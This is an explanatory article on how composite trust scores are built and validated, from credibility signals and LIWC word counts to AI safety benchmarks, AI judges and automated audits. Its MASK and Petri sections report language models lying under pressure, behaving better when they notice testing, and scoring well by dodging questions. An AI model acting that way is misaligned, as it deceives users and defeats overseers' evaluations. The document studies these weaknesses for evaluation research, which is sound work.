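# Composite trust scores: combining many weak signals into one number for texts, news sources and AI models

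## What a composite trust score is and how one is built

A composite trust score combines several imperfect measurements of a text, news site, AI model or company into a single number, which readers take as a verdict on the subject's honesty, credibility or safety. For example, text-analysis programs count words in a speech or an email and report how "authentic" the writer sounds. News-rating services such as NewsGuard score whole websites out of 100. AI researchers test language models on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, and average the scores. Scorecards such as the AI Safety Index combine experts' grades for each AI company into one overall grade.

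People who build composite trust scores work in different fields but use much the same method. A good manual for it comes from another field, the ranking of countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a guide for statisticians who build indexes of things like competitiveness or technological progress. It likens such an index to a mathematical model, in that building one depends more on craftsmanship than on rules that all scientists accept.

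A *signal* is one observable feature that someone takes as a hint of trustworthiness, such as a named author, a misleading headline or, for a chatbot, a refused request. A *detector* is the procedure that turns a signal into a value: a word count, a trained classifier, a human rater or an AI judge. A *composite score* is the single number produced by combining several signals with a fixed rule or averaged judgement. The *construct* is what the score's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as honesty or safety. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 papers in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*. They describe the same two-stage design, in which software detects separate signals and an algorithm merges them, and note that the field has no standard scale for the result.

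### Five steps, worked through on one article

In this invented example, an article checker runs ten weak detectors, each somewhat better than guessing, over a news article. It reports one "manipulation score" from 0 to 100, where a higher number means more manipulation. The article is about a rise in water bills and has 800 words in 40 sentences, with no byline.

**Choosing the signals.** This step should begin with a definition of what the score is meant to measure, and the OECD handbook advises builders to work from that, regardless of what data are available. For manipulation, the definition here is an attempt to change what readers believe or do by getting round their judgement. Designers can then draw on *Credibility Signals* (2018), a catalogue begun by a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards. The group later listed more than 200 signals.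 In *Evaluating Web Content Using the W3C Credibility Signals* (2022), Avilés Podgurski, Zaczynska and Rehm picked 23 signals, most of them based on features of the language. They asked whether earlier research linked a signal to credibility, how hard it would be for a program to measure, how hard it would be for a publisher to fake, and whether independent programs would reach the same value. Two of these four criteria concern ease of measurement, so an informative signal that is hard to measure, such as the omission of a fact that would change a reader's mind, tends to be dropped at the start.

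**Detecting the signals.** Some detectors only count features of the article, while others use a classifier or a list of words scored for emotional intensity. Even simple counting can go wrong. When Avilés Podgurski and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf grammar tool over web pages, most of the "errors" it flagged were names, and the team also had to filter out British spellings.

**Putting the signals on a common scale.** One detector returns a yes or no, another a probability, and another a number of exclamation marks per sentence, so their outputs can't be added directly. The checker converts each to a value between 0 and 1 by fixing two end points and drawing a straight line between them. Most of its end points come from Alpaca's *Credibility Signals*, the documentation of a real program, which lists 24 subscores and their rules. Alpaca rates credibility, so its scale runs in the opposite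 direction from the checker's. An article with no exclamation marks scores 1 on Alpaca's scale, and one with 0.05 or more per sentence scores 0.

| Signal | What the detector finds | When the value reaches 1 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing author | No name | No author named | 1.0 |
| Clickbait headline | Classifier gives 0.70 | Classifier is certain | 0.7 |
| Exclamation marks | 1 in 40 sentences | 0.05 per sentence | 0.5 |
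| Question marks | 3 in 40 sentences | 0.15 per sentence | 0.5 |
| Words in capitals | 2 | 10 words | 0.2 |
| Emotional words | Average intensity 0.15 | Average intensity 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Opinion words | 12% of all words | 20% of all words | 0.6 |
| Language errors | 16 in 800 words | 0.2 per word | 0.1 |
| Missing outside links | No links | No links (three links give 0) | 1.0 |
| Swear words | None | 3 words | 0.0 |

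Other scaling rules would give other values. *Min-max* scaling uses the lowest and highest values in a whole collection of articles as the end points. If those are 0 and 0.25 exclamation marks per sentence, the water-bill article gets 0.025 / 0.25 = 0.1 for this signal instead of 0.5. One extreme article can thus set the scale for all the others. A *z-score* is the value minus the collection's average, divided by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the average is 0.010 and the standard deviation is 0.015, the article's z-score is (0.025 − 0.010) / 0.015 = 1, or one standard deviation above average.

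**Weighting and adding.** The checker multiplies each value by a weight, adds the products and multiplies by 100:

score = 100 × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the values in the table and w₁ to w₁₀ are the weights, which add up to 1. With equal weights of 0.1, the values sum to 4.9 and the article scores 49. The OECD handbook points out that equal weights are still weights, and that all weights are value judgements. Alpaca's builders made their weights visible, with 0.8 for the readability of the text and 0.3 for a named author. Some of the weights depend on the result. The swearing subscore has a weight of 1 if any swear word appears and 0 if none does, so clean language does not raise an article's score.

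In the invented checker, three swear words would have raised the score from 49 to 59, so their absence exactly offsets the ten points added for the missing byline. Good results on some components offsetting a bad result on another is called *compensation*, and every plain weighted sum allows it.

**Showing the result.** The makers can publish the score of 49 as it is, or turn it into a label by setting *cut-offs*, the values at which the label changes. With cut-offs at 40 and 70, the article falls in the middle band, labelled "some signs of manipulation". They can also publish a *percentile rank*, the percentage of a *reference group* that scores below a given case. If 820 of 1,000 stored articles score below 49, the article is at the 82nd percentile, which sounds much worse than 49 out of 100.

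A cut-off also turns the score into a yes-or-no test, which people judge by its error rates. If the checker shows a warning on every article that scores 40 or more, its *sensitivity* is the share of manipulative articles that receive the warning, and its *specificity* is the share of non-manipulative articles that don't. The *base rate* is the share of all articles that are manipulative, whether or not they receive a warning.

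The OECD handbook's checklist has ten steps. Most of the additional steps are work that users never see, such as filling in missing values or recalculating the index with other weights to see how much the ranks change.

### Reliability and construct validity

A second run of the checker on the water-bill article gives 49 again. *Reliability* is the agreement between repeated or closely similar measurements of the same thing. The same software trivially gives the same text the same score, so psychologists also check whether the parts of a score rise and fall together. Xu and Hernández-Perlines (2026) did this in *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant*, for an index that researchers compute by counting digital-economy terms in Chinese companies' annual reports. Its six parts had a reliability of 0.70 on a coefficient called omega, which estimates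 how much of the variation in the total comes from what the parts share and has a maximum of 1. Xu and Hernández-Perlines call that modest.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. This is simple to test where an accepted right answer exists. Avilés Podgurski and colleagues compared their program's output with existing labels and found that it correctly classified news as fake or real 63% of the time. It matched ratings on a five-point credibility scale 28% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

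For manipulation, honesty or safety, there is no certain right answer to check a score against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) address this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a researcher who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learns that the psychiatrist rated an easygoing patient as rigid partly because he had straightened a crooked desk blotter. The psychiatrist's rating is also fallible, and there is no more reason to treat it as the truth than the test. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. Cronbach and Meehl argue that this evidence must come from many sources because no single criterion is enough.

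Their worked example is a hypothetical test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.) As a prediction of sweating, the .50 needs no interpretation. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might just as well measure academic ambition. They then add findings that make ambition look like a weak explanation. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders score highest on it and psychopathic personalities lowest. X also has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, though one would expect a measure of ambition to correlate with both.

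Anyone who claims to measure a construct must first state what they expect it to go along with and what they don't. Cronbach and Meehl call this web of expected relations a *nomological network*. For the checker, the network might include the predictions that articles from paid influence campaigns score higher than news-agency reports, and that an honest account of an earthquake does not score high merely because it contains many emotional words. If two people attach different networks to the same word, the same evidence will convince one and not the other. For example, a reader who thinks manipulation is mainly the omission of facts has no reason to accept a validation that covers only emotive language.

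Four years later, Campbell and Fiske (1959) named two sides of this evidence in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. *Convergent* validity means that different measures of the same construct agree, and *discriminant* validity means that measures of different constructs do not agree too closely. They place reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, on a continuum with validity, which is agreement between very different ones. They illustrate the danger of relying on reliability alone with 1934 data on schoolchildren, who were assessed for honesty, courtesy and other traits through both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of honesty had a reliability of .80, but they correlated only .12 with honesty on the word-association test and .14 with *courtesy* on that test. Within the classmates' ratings, honesty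 and courtesy correlated .74, nearly as high as honesty's own reliability. The children were apparently reporting a general impression of who was nice, which the .80 reliability alone would not have revealed.

The checker may likewise be measuring informality, since capitals, exclamation marks, spelling errors and a missing byline also appear on amateur blogs. Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate the minimum share of a score's variation that is irrelevant by squaring a correlation. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. In the same way, if the manipulation score correlated .60 with a good measure of informal style, at least 36% of its reliable variation would have nothing to do with manipulation,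 provided that the makers' definition does not count informality as part of manipulation.

All this assumes that the makers have defined what they are measuring, which is far from certain in the fields that produce trust scores. In *Believing in Credibility Measures*, Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 259 scales that media researchers used between 1951 and 2018 and found no consensus on what credibility is or how to measure it. AI testing has a similar problem. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested notions such as "harmlessness", and only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care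 whether a model can do mathematics, not how it scores on any particular mathematics benchmark. The gap between test and construct is at least as wide for safety.

### Reflective and formative scores

How to test a score also depends on the assumed direction of causation between its parts and what it measures. In a *reflective* score, the parts are effects of one underlying trait. Anxiety, for example, makes people tense and makes their palms sweat, so these signs tend to appear together. In a *formative* score, the parts make up the construct because whoever defines it decided so. Edwards and Bagozzi give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers define as a composite of specific components. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (2025) describes a reflective construct as existing whether or not anyone measures it, and a formative one as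 existing because of the combination of its indicators.

With M for manipulation, a reflective model of the checker has one equation for each detector, xᵢ = λᵢM + eᵢ, where λᵢ is how strongly manipulation drives that signal and eᵢ is the detector's own error. The formative version is the weighted sum from the fourth step, with the score on the left-hand side. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, considers this two-way split too coarse and distinguishes a further case, in which the parts cause the construct but are not its only causes, so the equation needs an extra term for the causes the list leaves out.

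The choice affects what happens when someone edits the list. Removing the swearing detector from a reflective score may make the score less reliable, according to Kruasom, but it still measures much the same thing. Removing it from a formative score can change what the construct is. Low correlations among the ten detectors would count against a reflective reading but are compatible with a formative one, just as income and education both belong to social status even though they need not rise together. High correlations don't settle the question, because they can also come from a shared method, as with the schoolchildren's ratings.

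The article checker's score is formative, because somebody chose ten features and added them up. Its label implies that it is reflective, because a reader who sees "manipulation score: 49" will suppose that the article contains some amount of manipulation and that the program has found it. Real scores blur the distinction in the same way. Xu and Hernández-Perlines conclude that neither the literature nor their 46,799 yearly company records can settle whether the digital-transformation index is formative or reflective, although researchers routinely use it to compare companies as if its parts all measured one thing.

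## What the separate signals pick up, in texts and in models

Most of the article checker's scaling rules come from Alpaca, whose formula is published, so anyone can work out what kind of page scores well.

### What Alpaca rewards

Alpaca defines credibility as a property of the text, regardless of who wrote it or where it appeared. Two of its subscores nevertheless concern the author and the website. A page that names an author gets 1 on a subscore with a multiplier of 0.3, no matter who the author is or whether the name is real. A page whose address ends in .org, .edu or .gov gets a bonus with a multiplier of 0.2.

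Other subscores measure length. An article gets 0 for word count if it has 300 words or fewer and 1 if it has 900 or more, and the score rises linearly in between. This subscore has a multiplier of 0.5. Sentence count works the same way between 5 and 30 sentences, with a multiplier of 0.3. The water-bill article has 800 words in 40 sentences, so it gets (800 − 300) / 600 = 0.83 for words and 1 for sentences. Suppose an editor cuts it to 300 words in 15 sentences and keeps every fact. The two subscores fall to 0 and 0.4, and the weighted sum falls by 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.60, which is twice the drop from removing a byline.

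Avilés Podgurski and colleagues also called their 2022 program ALPACA, and it used nearly the same signals with different weights. They published each signal's correlation with credibility in two sets of web pages. One set had 242 pages that people had rated on a five-point credibility scale. The other had 100 real and 100 fake news pages about politics and celebrity gossip, with labels largely from fact-checking sites. In the table, a positive correlation means that pages with more of the signal tended to be more credible, and an asterisk marks a correlation that chance alone would rarely produce.

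| Feature | Full marks in Alpaca's documentation | Multiplier there | Weight in 2022 | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with being real news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named author | Any author | 0.3 | 0.1 | .09 | −.13 |
| Address ending | .org, .edu or .gov | 0.2 | 0.5 | .17* | .22* |
| Words in text | 900 or more | 0.5 | 0.3 | −.01 | .33* |
| Words in title | 25 or more | 0.3 | 0.35, against long titles | −.08 | −.20* |
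| Average word length | 8 letters or more | 0.3 | 0.3 | .25* | −.01 |
| Exclamation marks | None | 0 or 0.2 | 0.4 | −.28* | −.06 |
| Emotional words | None | 0.6 | 0.7 | −.16* | −.23* |
| Outside links | Three or more | 0.3 | 0.1 | −.21* | .01 |
| Varied vocabulary | No word repeated | 0.4 | 0 | .02 | −.35* |

Of the 23 signals, only the address ending and the emotional words had a clear relation to credibility in both sets. Having a named author had no clear relation to credibility in either set. Long words and an absence of exclamation marks went with high ratings but did not separate real news from fake. Avilés Podgurski and colleagues suggest that the two sets may differ in style or in how their compilers chose the pages. Another possible reason is that raters respond to professional polish, which a publisher of fake news can copy.

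Some rules in the documentation contradict this evidence. The documented version rewards long titles, although in the news set they were more common in fake news, and the 2022 version penalizes them. It also rewards a varied vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. That ratio falls as a text gets longer and words repeat, so the vocabulary subscore works against the word-count subscore.

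The combined score did a little better than most of its parts. It correlated .29 with the ratings and .30 with the news labels, and most pages scored between 0.45 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Avilés Podgurski and colleagues had expected less credible pages to have a few bad subscores among many good ones, so they doubled the weight of any subscore below 0.25, but this did not spread the scores out much. They also chose the weights partly by looking at the pages on which they then tested the program, which they acknowledge may have biased the results.

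Style and genre can therefore change the score independently of the writer's honesty. A trade association's press release with an .org address, long words, a named contact and no exclamation marks would score well on most of the rules, even if its central claim were false. An angry but accurate post by a tenant whose flat has flooded would score badly.

### Signals studied one at a time

Alpaca is unusual in combining signals from several categories. Srba and colleagues call the field "highly fragmented" in *A survey on automatic credibility assessment using textual credibility signals* (2026), which covers papers published before May 2024. Papers that combine several categories of signal form the survey's smallest group. Most of them rely on shallow features, such as the number of hashtags, and add them up with simple weights. Other researchers have built much better detectors for single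 signals, such as persuasion techniques or claims that fact-checkers have already examined, but often do not mention that these could be used in a credibility score.

One reason is a shortage of data. Learning which signals matter requires texts labeled for each signal and for overall credibility. The best-annotated collection the survey describes has only 40 articles, for which six annotators marked 16 signals and experts rated overall credibility. A statistical procedure that dropped uninformative signals one by one kept two of the eight that concern content, clickbait titles and slippery-slope arguments. With so few articles, the procedure could easily have kept a different pair on another sample.

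Many researchers instead use collections of fake and real news and treat "fake" as "not credible", as Avilés Podgurski and colleagues did for half of their test. Srba and colleagues object that content can lack credibility without being false. People also disagree about which signals matter. In a study of 28 signals, academics and students ranked logical fallacies, partisanship and clickbait titles high, while social media users found them unimportant.

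The most promising results in the survey come from Leite and colleagues, who had language models answer a separate question about each signal, such as whether an article makes sensationalist claims, and combined the answers. Twelve of the 19 signals were statistically associated with whether the article was true. The method reached 86.7% of the performance of a model trained on labelled articles from the same domain. It beat such a model by 63% when the training articles came from one domain, such as politics, and the test articles from another, such as celebrity gossip. The method worked well because it combined many signals, and no small group of them accounted for the result. The signals' usefulness still varied with genre. Checking the credibility of an article's sources helped mainly with political stories, and checking for expert quotations helped mainly with entertainment news.

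### LIWC's "Authenticity"

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists have developed since the 1990s, looks up each word of a text in a dictionary and reports the percentage of words in each of more than 100 categories. In "I am happy today", for example, one of the four words is a first-person singular pronoun and one expresses positive emotion, so each of those categories gets 25%. Authenticity is one of four summary measures that combine several categories by a proprietary formula, and LIWC reports it as a percentile.

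The categories are public. According to Markowitz, Kouchaki and colleagues, in *Authentic First Impressions Relate to Interpersonal, Social, and Entrepreneurial Success*, four kinds of word raise the score: references to oneself ("I"), insight words ("aware"), words that draw distinctions ("but") and words for relations such as place ("above"). Third-person singular pronouns ("she") lower it, as do words that contrast reality with what ought to be ("must"). Take two invented sentences about the same burst pipe:

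- I became aware of the leak above my desk, but I carried on working.
- She must have seen the leak when she checked the office.

The first sentence has many words that raise the score, and the second has many that lower it. Either sentence could be true or false, and a liar who claims to have been at the desk would naturally write the first.

The formula for LIWC's Authenticity score draws on research on lying, including *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003), a series of studies that induced people to be honest or deceptive and compared the words they used. LIWC's makers now describe Authenticity as having less to do with deception than with self-monitoring, the degree to which people watch and filter what they say. Speeches written in advance and socially cautious texts tend to score low, while spontaneous conversations between close friends tend to score high. A truthful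 statement that someone has carefully redrafted is therefore at a disadvantage.

Most published tests of the measure examine whether "authentic" language makes a good impression, which doesn't depend on whether the speaker is telling the truth. Markowitz and colleagues paired strangers for online chats of 7 to 10 minutes about the one thing they would change about themselves. Across 294 pairs, the conversation's Authenticity score correlated .127 with how much the partners liked and felt connected to each other, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between pairs. Higher scores were also associated with more views and comments on 2,655 TED talks, investment in 478 business pitches on the television show *Shark Tank*, and more likes and retweets on Twitter.

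Markowitz and colleagues distinguish authenticity from honesty, noting that a person can communicate authentically without telling the truth. But a few pages later they describe the LIWC index as reflecting "honest, unfiltered, and spontaneous speech". A reader who saw only that description would reasonably take a low score as a sign of lying.

A Spanish experiment by Masip tested the link with lying more closely. Seventy-eight people each wrote a story by hand and then judged whether another participant's story was true, and their judgements were no better than chance. Some LIWC categories, counted with the Spanish dictionary, classified 68% of the stories correctly, so word counts can carry information that human readers miss. But the result comes from selected individual categories in one kind of text, and does not show that the Authenticity formula would do as well on a politician's speech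 or a company's email.

The word counts can themselves be wrong. In Hunter and Grant's *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, two forensic linguists checked by hand how the program had coded posts by eight users of a white nationalist forum. In some categories, only 49.6% of the words LIWC assigned belonged there, and in some it found only 41.7% of the words that did belong. For instance, LIWC counts "mad" as anger in "they're mad about each other" and misses the negation in "not happy".

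LIWC's makers reply that such errors fade in a large body of text, because someone who uses "mad" in a friendly sense will probably use other positive words too. Hunter and Grant answer that audience, genre and topic affect word choice, so the errors need not cancel out. Their sample was small and came from an unusual community. They did not test Authenticity itself, but its formula also relies on looking up words without their context.

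### AI models as judges of AI models

To test a chatbot's safety, researchers send it harmful requests and then decide whether each answer is harmful. Because there are thousands of answers, they usually leave that decision to another AI model, called the judge. The judge receives the answer and a rubric (written scoring instructions) and returns a label or a number. The judge and its rubric together form the detector.

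In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much a benchmark's result depends on its scorer, meaning the judge model, rubric and scale. They chose five benchmarks that take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies and so appear to measure the same thing. They then scored each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers, which gave 25 combinations, including the five benchmarks as published.

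They ran all 25 on 13 open models. Four were well-known general models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and six were popular versions that other developers had adapted, for example for finance or medicine. The remaining three were "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers rated that same answer, so any difference between scorers comes from the scoring. On the prompts of the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, for example, the five scorers gave very different results:

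| Scorer | Judge model | What counts as unsafe | Share of the same answers labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any sort of answer | About 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of violating policy | About 29% |
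| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

Across all the combinations, a model's unsafe rate varied more when the scorer changed (median standard deviation 0.155) than when the prompts changed (0.099). This was true for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive because their sample is small. They changed the judge and the rubric together, so the experiment does not show which of the two matters more.

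The scorers' agreement also depended on the prompt. HarmEval's makers kept prompts that an older classifier rated as highly toxic, and the scorers disagreed most about answers to these. They agreed more on prompts that ask for something specific and checkable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that caused the most disagreement and found many borderline cases, such as a question about how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others check for usable instructions. Some label a refusal unsafe if the model goes on to explain the topic.

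The models' safety rankings changed mostly in the middle. The researchers left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of this comparison because it labels almost everything unsafe. Google's Gemma-2 ranked among the three safest models in every combination, and two of the abliterated models always ranked among the four least safe. But one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places, and one adapted for medicine moved across six. Switching benchmarks could reverse someone's choice between two such models.

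Khan and Hadfield-Menell used Campbell and Fiske's method, with harm categories in place of traits, to test which kinds of harm the benchmarks measure consistently. If fraud is a real and separate category, two benchmarks' fraud rankings of models should agree with each other more closely than one benchmark's fraud ranking agrees with its rankings for other harms. Four of the ten categories passed this test. For fraud, the correlation was .842 between benchmarks and .813 within a benchmark. Adult content, physical harm and economic harm passed by less than .01 each. Illegal activity, malware and financial advice narrowly failed. The combined category of hate, harassment and violence (.387 against .719), political campaigning (.372 against .759) and privacy (.290 against .685) failed by a wide margin.

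Even the passing results deserve caution, because scores for different harms within one benchmark correlated at about .8. A model that resists requests for help with fraud also tends to resist requests for adult content, so much of what these benchmarks measure may be a general readiness to refuse.

### Separating lying from being wrong

Refusing harmful requests is weak evidence that a model is honest. Many tests of truthfulness compare a model's answers with the facts, so they don't distinguish mistakes from lies. A model that repeats a popular myth it has learned scores badly although it hasn't lied. The same tests give a good score to a model that has the facts right, even if it would readily misstate them when it had a reason to.

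*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, separates the two by asking about the same fact under different conditions. Suppose that the fact is whether a brand of heater was ever recalled. The test then runs as follows:

1. The researchers ask the model neutrally, in more than one way, whether there was a recall. If its answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief.
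2. They put the same question in a setting that rewards a particular answer, for example by telling the model that it works for the manufacturer and must reassure a worried customer.
3. An AI judge compares the answer given under pressure with the belief. If they contradict each other, the model has lied.
4. A separate comparison between the belief and the true answer measures accuracy.

A model that answers "recalled" when asked neutrally but tells the customer "never recalled" is accurate but dishonest. If it wrongly answered "no recall" both times, it would be inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues found that leading models that did well on truthfulness tests often lied under this kind of pressure, and that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest.

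MASK compares a model's statement under pressure with the belief recorded when the model is asked the same question without pressure. Nobody can do this with the writer of an email, so LIWC can only estimate honesty from style. The recorded belief is still inferred from the model's answers, so a model that gave the same false answer in both settings would pass as honest. The comparison also depends on an AI judge, as in the safety benchmarks. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model can do well by dodging the question.

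### Audits that rate whole conversations

MASK and the safety benchmarks use prompts that people wrote in advance. In an automated audit, an AI model called the auditor improvises its questions, probing the model under test over several turns, and a judge rates the transcript. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025 and updated it as Petri 2.0 in January 2026. Petri's auditor can also use tools, and its judge rates each transcript on 38 default dimensions. Petri 2.0 added measures against a model noticing that it is being tested and behaving better as a result.

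Petri is meant to find behaviour for people to examine. Its developers caution that its ratings are more useful for comparing models than as absolute values. Users who want a single score must choose for themselves which dimensions to include and how to combine them.

This raises the question of how to tell whether such a figure measures anything, when nobody has labelled the right answers. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, address it for a case like that of a Norwegian public agency that must choose a chatbot for its citizens, in a language with no suitable safety benchmark. Their own tool, SimpleAudit, runs a fixed list of scenarios. The judge gives each conversation a grade sᵢ from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and for N scenarios

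score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / (4N)

The *critical rate*, the share of scenarios graded 0, is reported separately because high grades on other scenarios can hide severe failures. With eight scenarios, seven grades of 4 and one of 0 give a score of 87.5, and so do four grades of 4 and four of 3. The critical rate is 12.5% in the first case and 0% in the second.

In place of labels, Gautam and colleagues propose three checks.

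**The score should respond to a known difference.** One test compared ordinary models with abliterated versions of the same models, using eight Norwegian scenarios and ten runs each. AUROC is the probability that a random run of the ordinary model scores higher than a random run of the altered one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It was between 0.89 and 1.00 for every model size, provided that the auditor and judge were large enough.

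**Differences in scores should come mainly from the model under test.** One study varied the target (the model under test), the auditor and the judge, and estimated how much of the variation in scores went with each. The target had the largest estimate, at 0.52, but the auditor (0.28) and judge (0.25) also had a considerable influence. Each estimate is calculated after setting the other factors aside, so the three need not add up to 1.

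**The score should become more stable over repeated runs.** For the ordinary models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, while the average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the nine runs are among the ten being averaged.

The choice of judge mattered most for severe failures. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated serious as minor or as passes. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5's verdicts differed from its own earlier ones in 4% of cases. Much of the remaining disagreement between good judges came from differences in strictness, which largely cancel out when the same judge rates two models and only the difference between their ratings is used.

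The effect of changing the auditor does not cancel out in this way. A weak auditor puts too little pressure on the models. A very strong one is good at finding faults, but it makes even the safer models fail, so the differences between models disappear and the auditor can rank them badly.

Gautam and colleagues state that passing these checks does not establish construct validity. The checks show that the score depends more on the model than on the apparatus, but experts in the field still have to judge whether the scenarios represent what safety means there. The known difference is also narrow, because abliteration removes refusals. A score that measured only the readiness to refuse could pass all three checks and still miss a model that gives confident, harmful medical advice.

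They then ran the same checks on Petri 2.0, with the same scenarios and its measures against test awareness switched off. The "concerning" dimension passed all three, with an AUROC above 0.99. Others failed, some because they measure properties unrelated to safety and some because they never registered anything. About a third of the 38 dimensions carried most of the information for comparing models, and they measured a mixture of safety, capability and how active the model was. An average over all 38 would mix these together, and the dimensions that never register anything would shrink the differences between models.

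Gautam and colleagues compared two families of open models, Borealis and Google's Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. The 27-billion-parameter Borealis scored 43.7 out of 100, 6.0 points above Gemma, and its critical rate was 15.3% against Gemma's 22.8%. In the scenarios about language, however, Borealis's critical rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's.

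## Adding up weak signals: independent evidence, shared error and base rates

Most of the signals discussed so far are weak on their own. Few of Alpaca's correlated above .3 with either of its two yardsticks. Many weak signals can add up to a strong one under some conditions, the main one being that the detectors make different mistakes.

### Why pooling helps

Suppose a detector's values for honest and manipulative articles form two equally wide bell curves, with a higher average for the manipulative articles. The *separation* d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. For one randomly drawn article of each kind, the detector gives the manipulative one the higher value with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With d = 0.5, the two curves overlap heavily and the probability is 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

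The natural way to combine detectors is through *likelihood ratios*. The likelihood ratio of a value is how common that value is among manipulative articles divided by how common it is among honest ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of manipulation by this ratio to get the new odds. If two detectors are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated within each group of articles, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. For the bell curves above, the log likelihood ratio of a value x is

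d·x − d²/2

where x is the number of standard deviations above the honest average. Adding this up over ten equally good, independent detectors gives a score that depends only on the sum of the ten values, so a plain sum is the best possible rule in that case. If the detectors differ in quality, each one's weight should be proportional to its separation.

If k such detectors are independent, the gap between the two averages of their sum is k·d, but the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √k because the random errors partly cancel. The combined separation is therefore d√k. If the article checker's ten detectors are independent and each has a separation of 0.5, their combined separation is 0.5 × √10 = 1.58, and the checker ranks a random manipulative article above a random honest one 87% of the time.

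### When detectors share errors

Real detectors are rarely independent. Excited amateur writers use both capitals and exclamation marks, so an honest but excited post will set off both detectors. If r is the correlation between any two detectors within each group of articles, the combined separation becomes

d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With r = 0.3, the ten detectors have a combined separation of 0.82, the same as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent detectors, and rank the pair correctly 72% of the time. Adding more detectors of the same quality and correlation raises the separation toward a limit of d/√r, or 0.91, so even a thousand of them would rank the pair correctly only about 74% of the time.

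The ceiling exists because a correlation of 0.3 splits each detector's error variance into a shared part, 0.3, and an individual part, 0.7. Averaging ten detectors cuts the individual part to 0.07 but leaves the shared part at 0.3, which is about 80% of the remaining error. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows more generally that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. Overlapping criteria at NewsGuard and redundant safety benchmarks raise the same problem.

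Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of shared error on panels of AI judges. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation where the same judges erred independently.

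Agreement among the judges was much weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the overlap comes from sentences that are hard for everybody, but difficulty explained at most about a third of the shortfall on any of the three main datasets. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much, since the three most correlated pairs were all models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to .46. Kohli's judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models may be less alike, but the number of judges on a panel does not show whether they are.

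### A bias common to every detector

A shared error can also be a consistent bias against one kind of writer. Suppose all ten detectors score an honest informal article 0.5 standard deviations higher than an honest formal one, and their other errors are independent. A single detector would rank the informal article as more manipulative 64% of the time, and the average of all ten would do so 87% of the time. The calculation is the same as before, because averaging reduces random error but not consistent bias.

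If half of the honest articles are informal, this kind of bias produces a correlation of only about 0.06 between detectors, which most people checking for redundancy would ignore.

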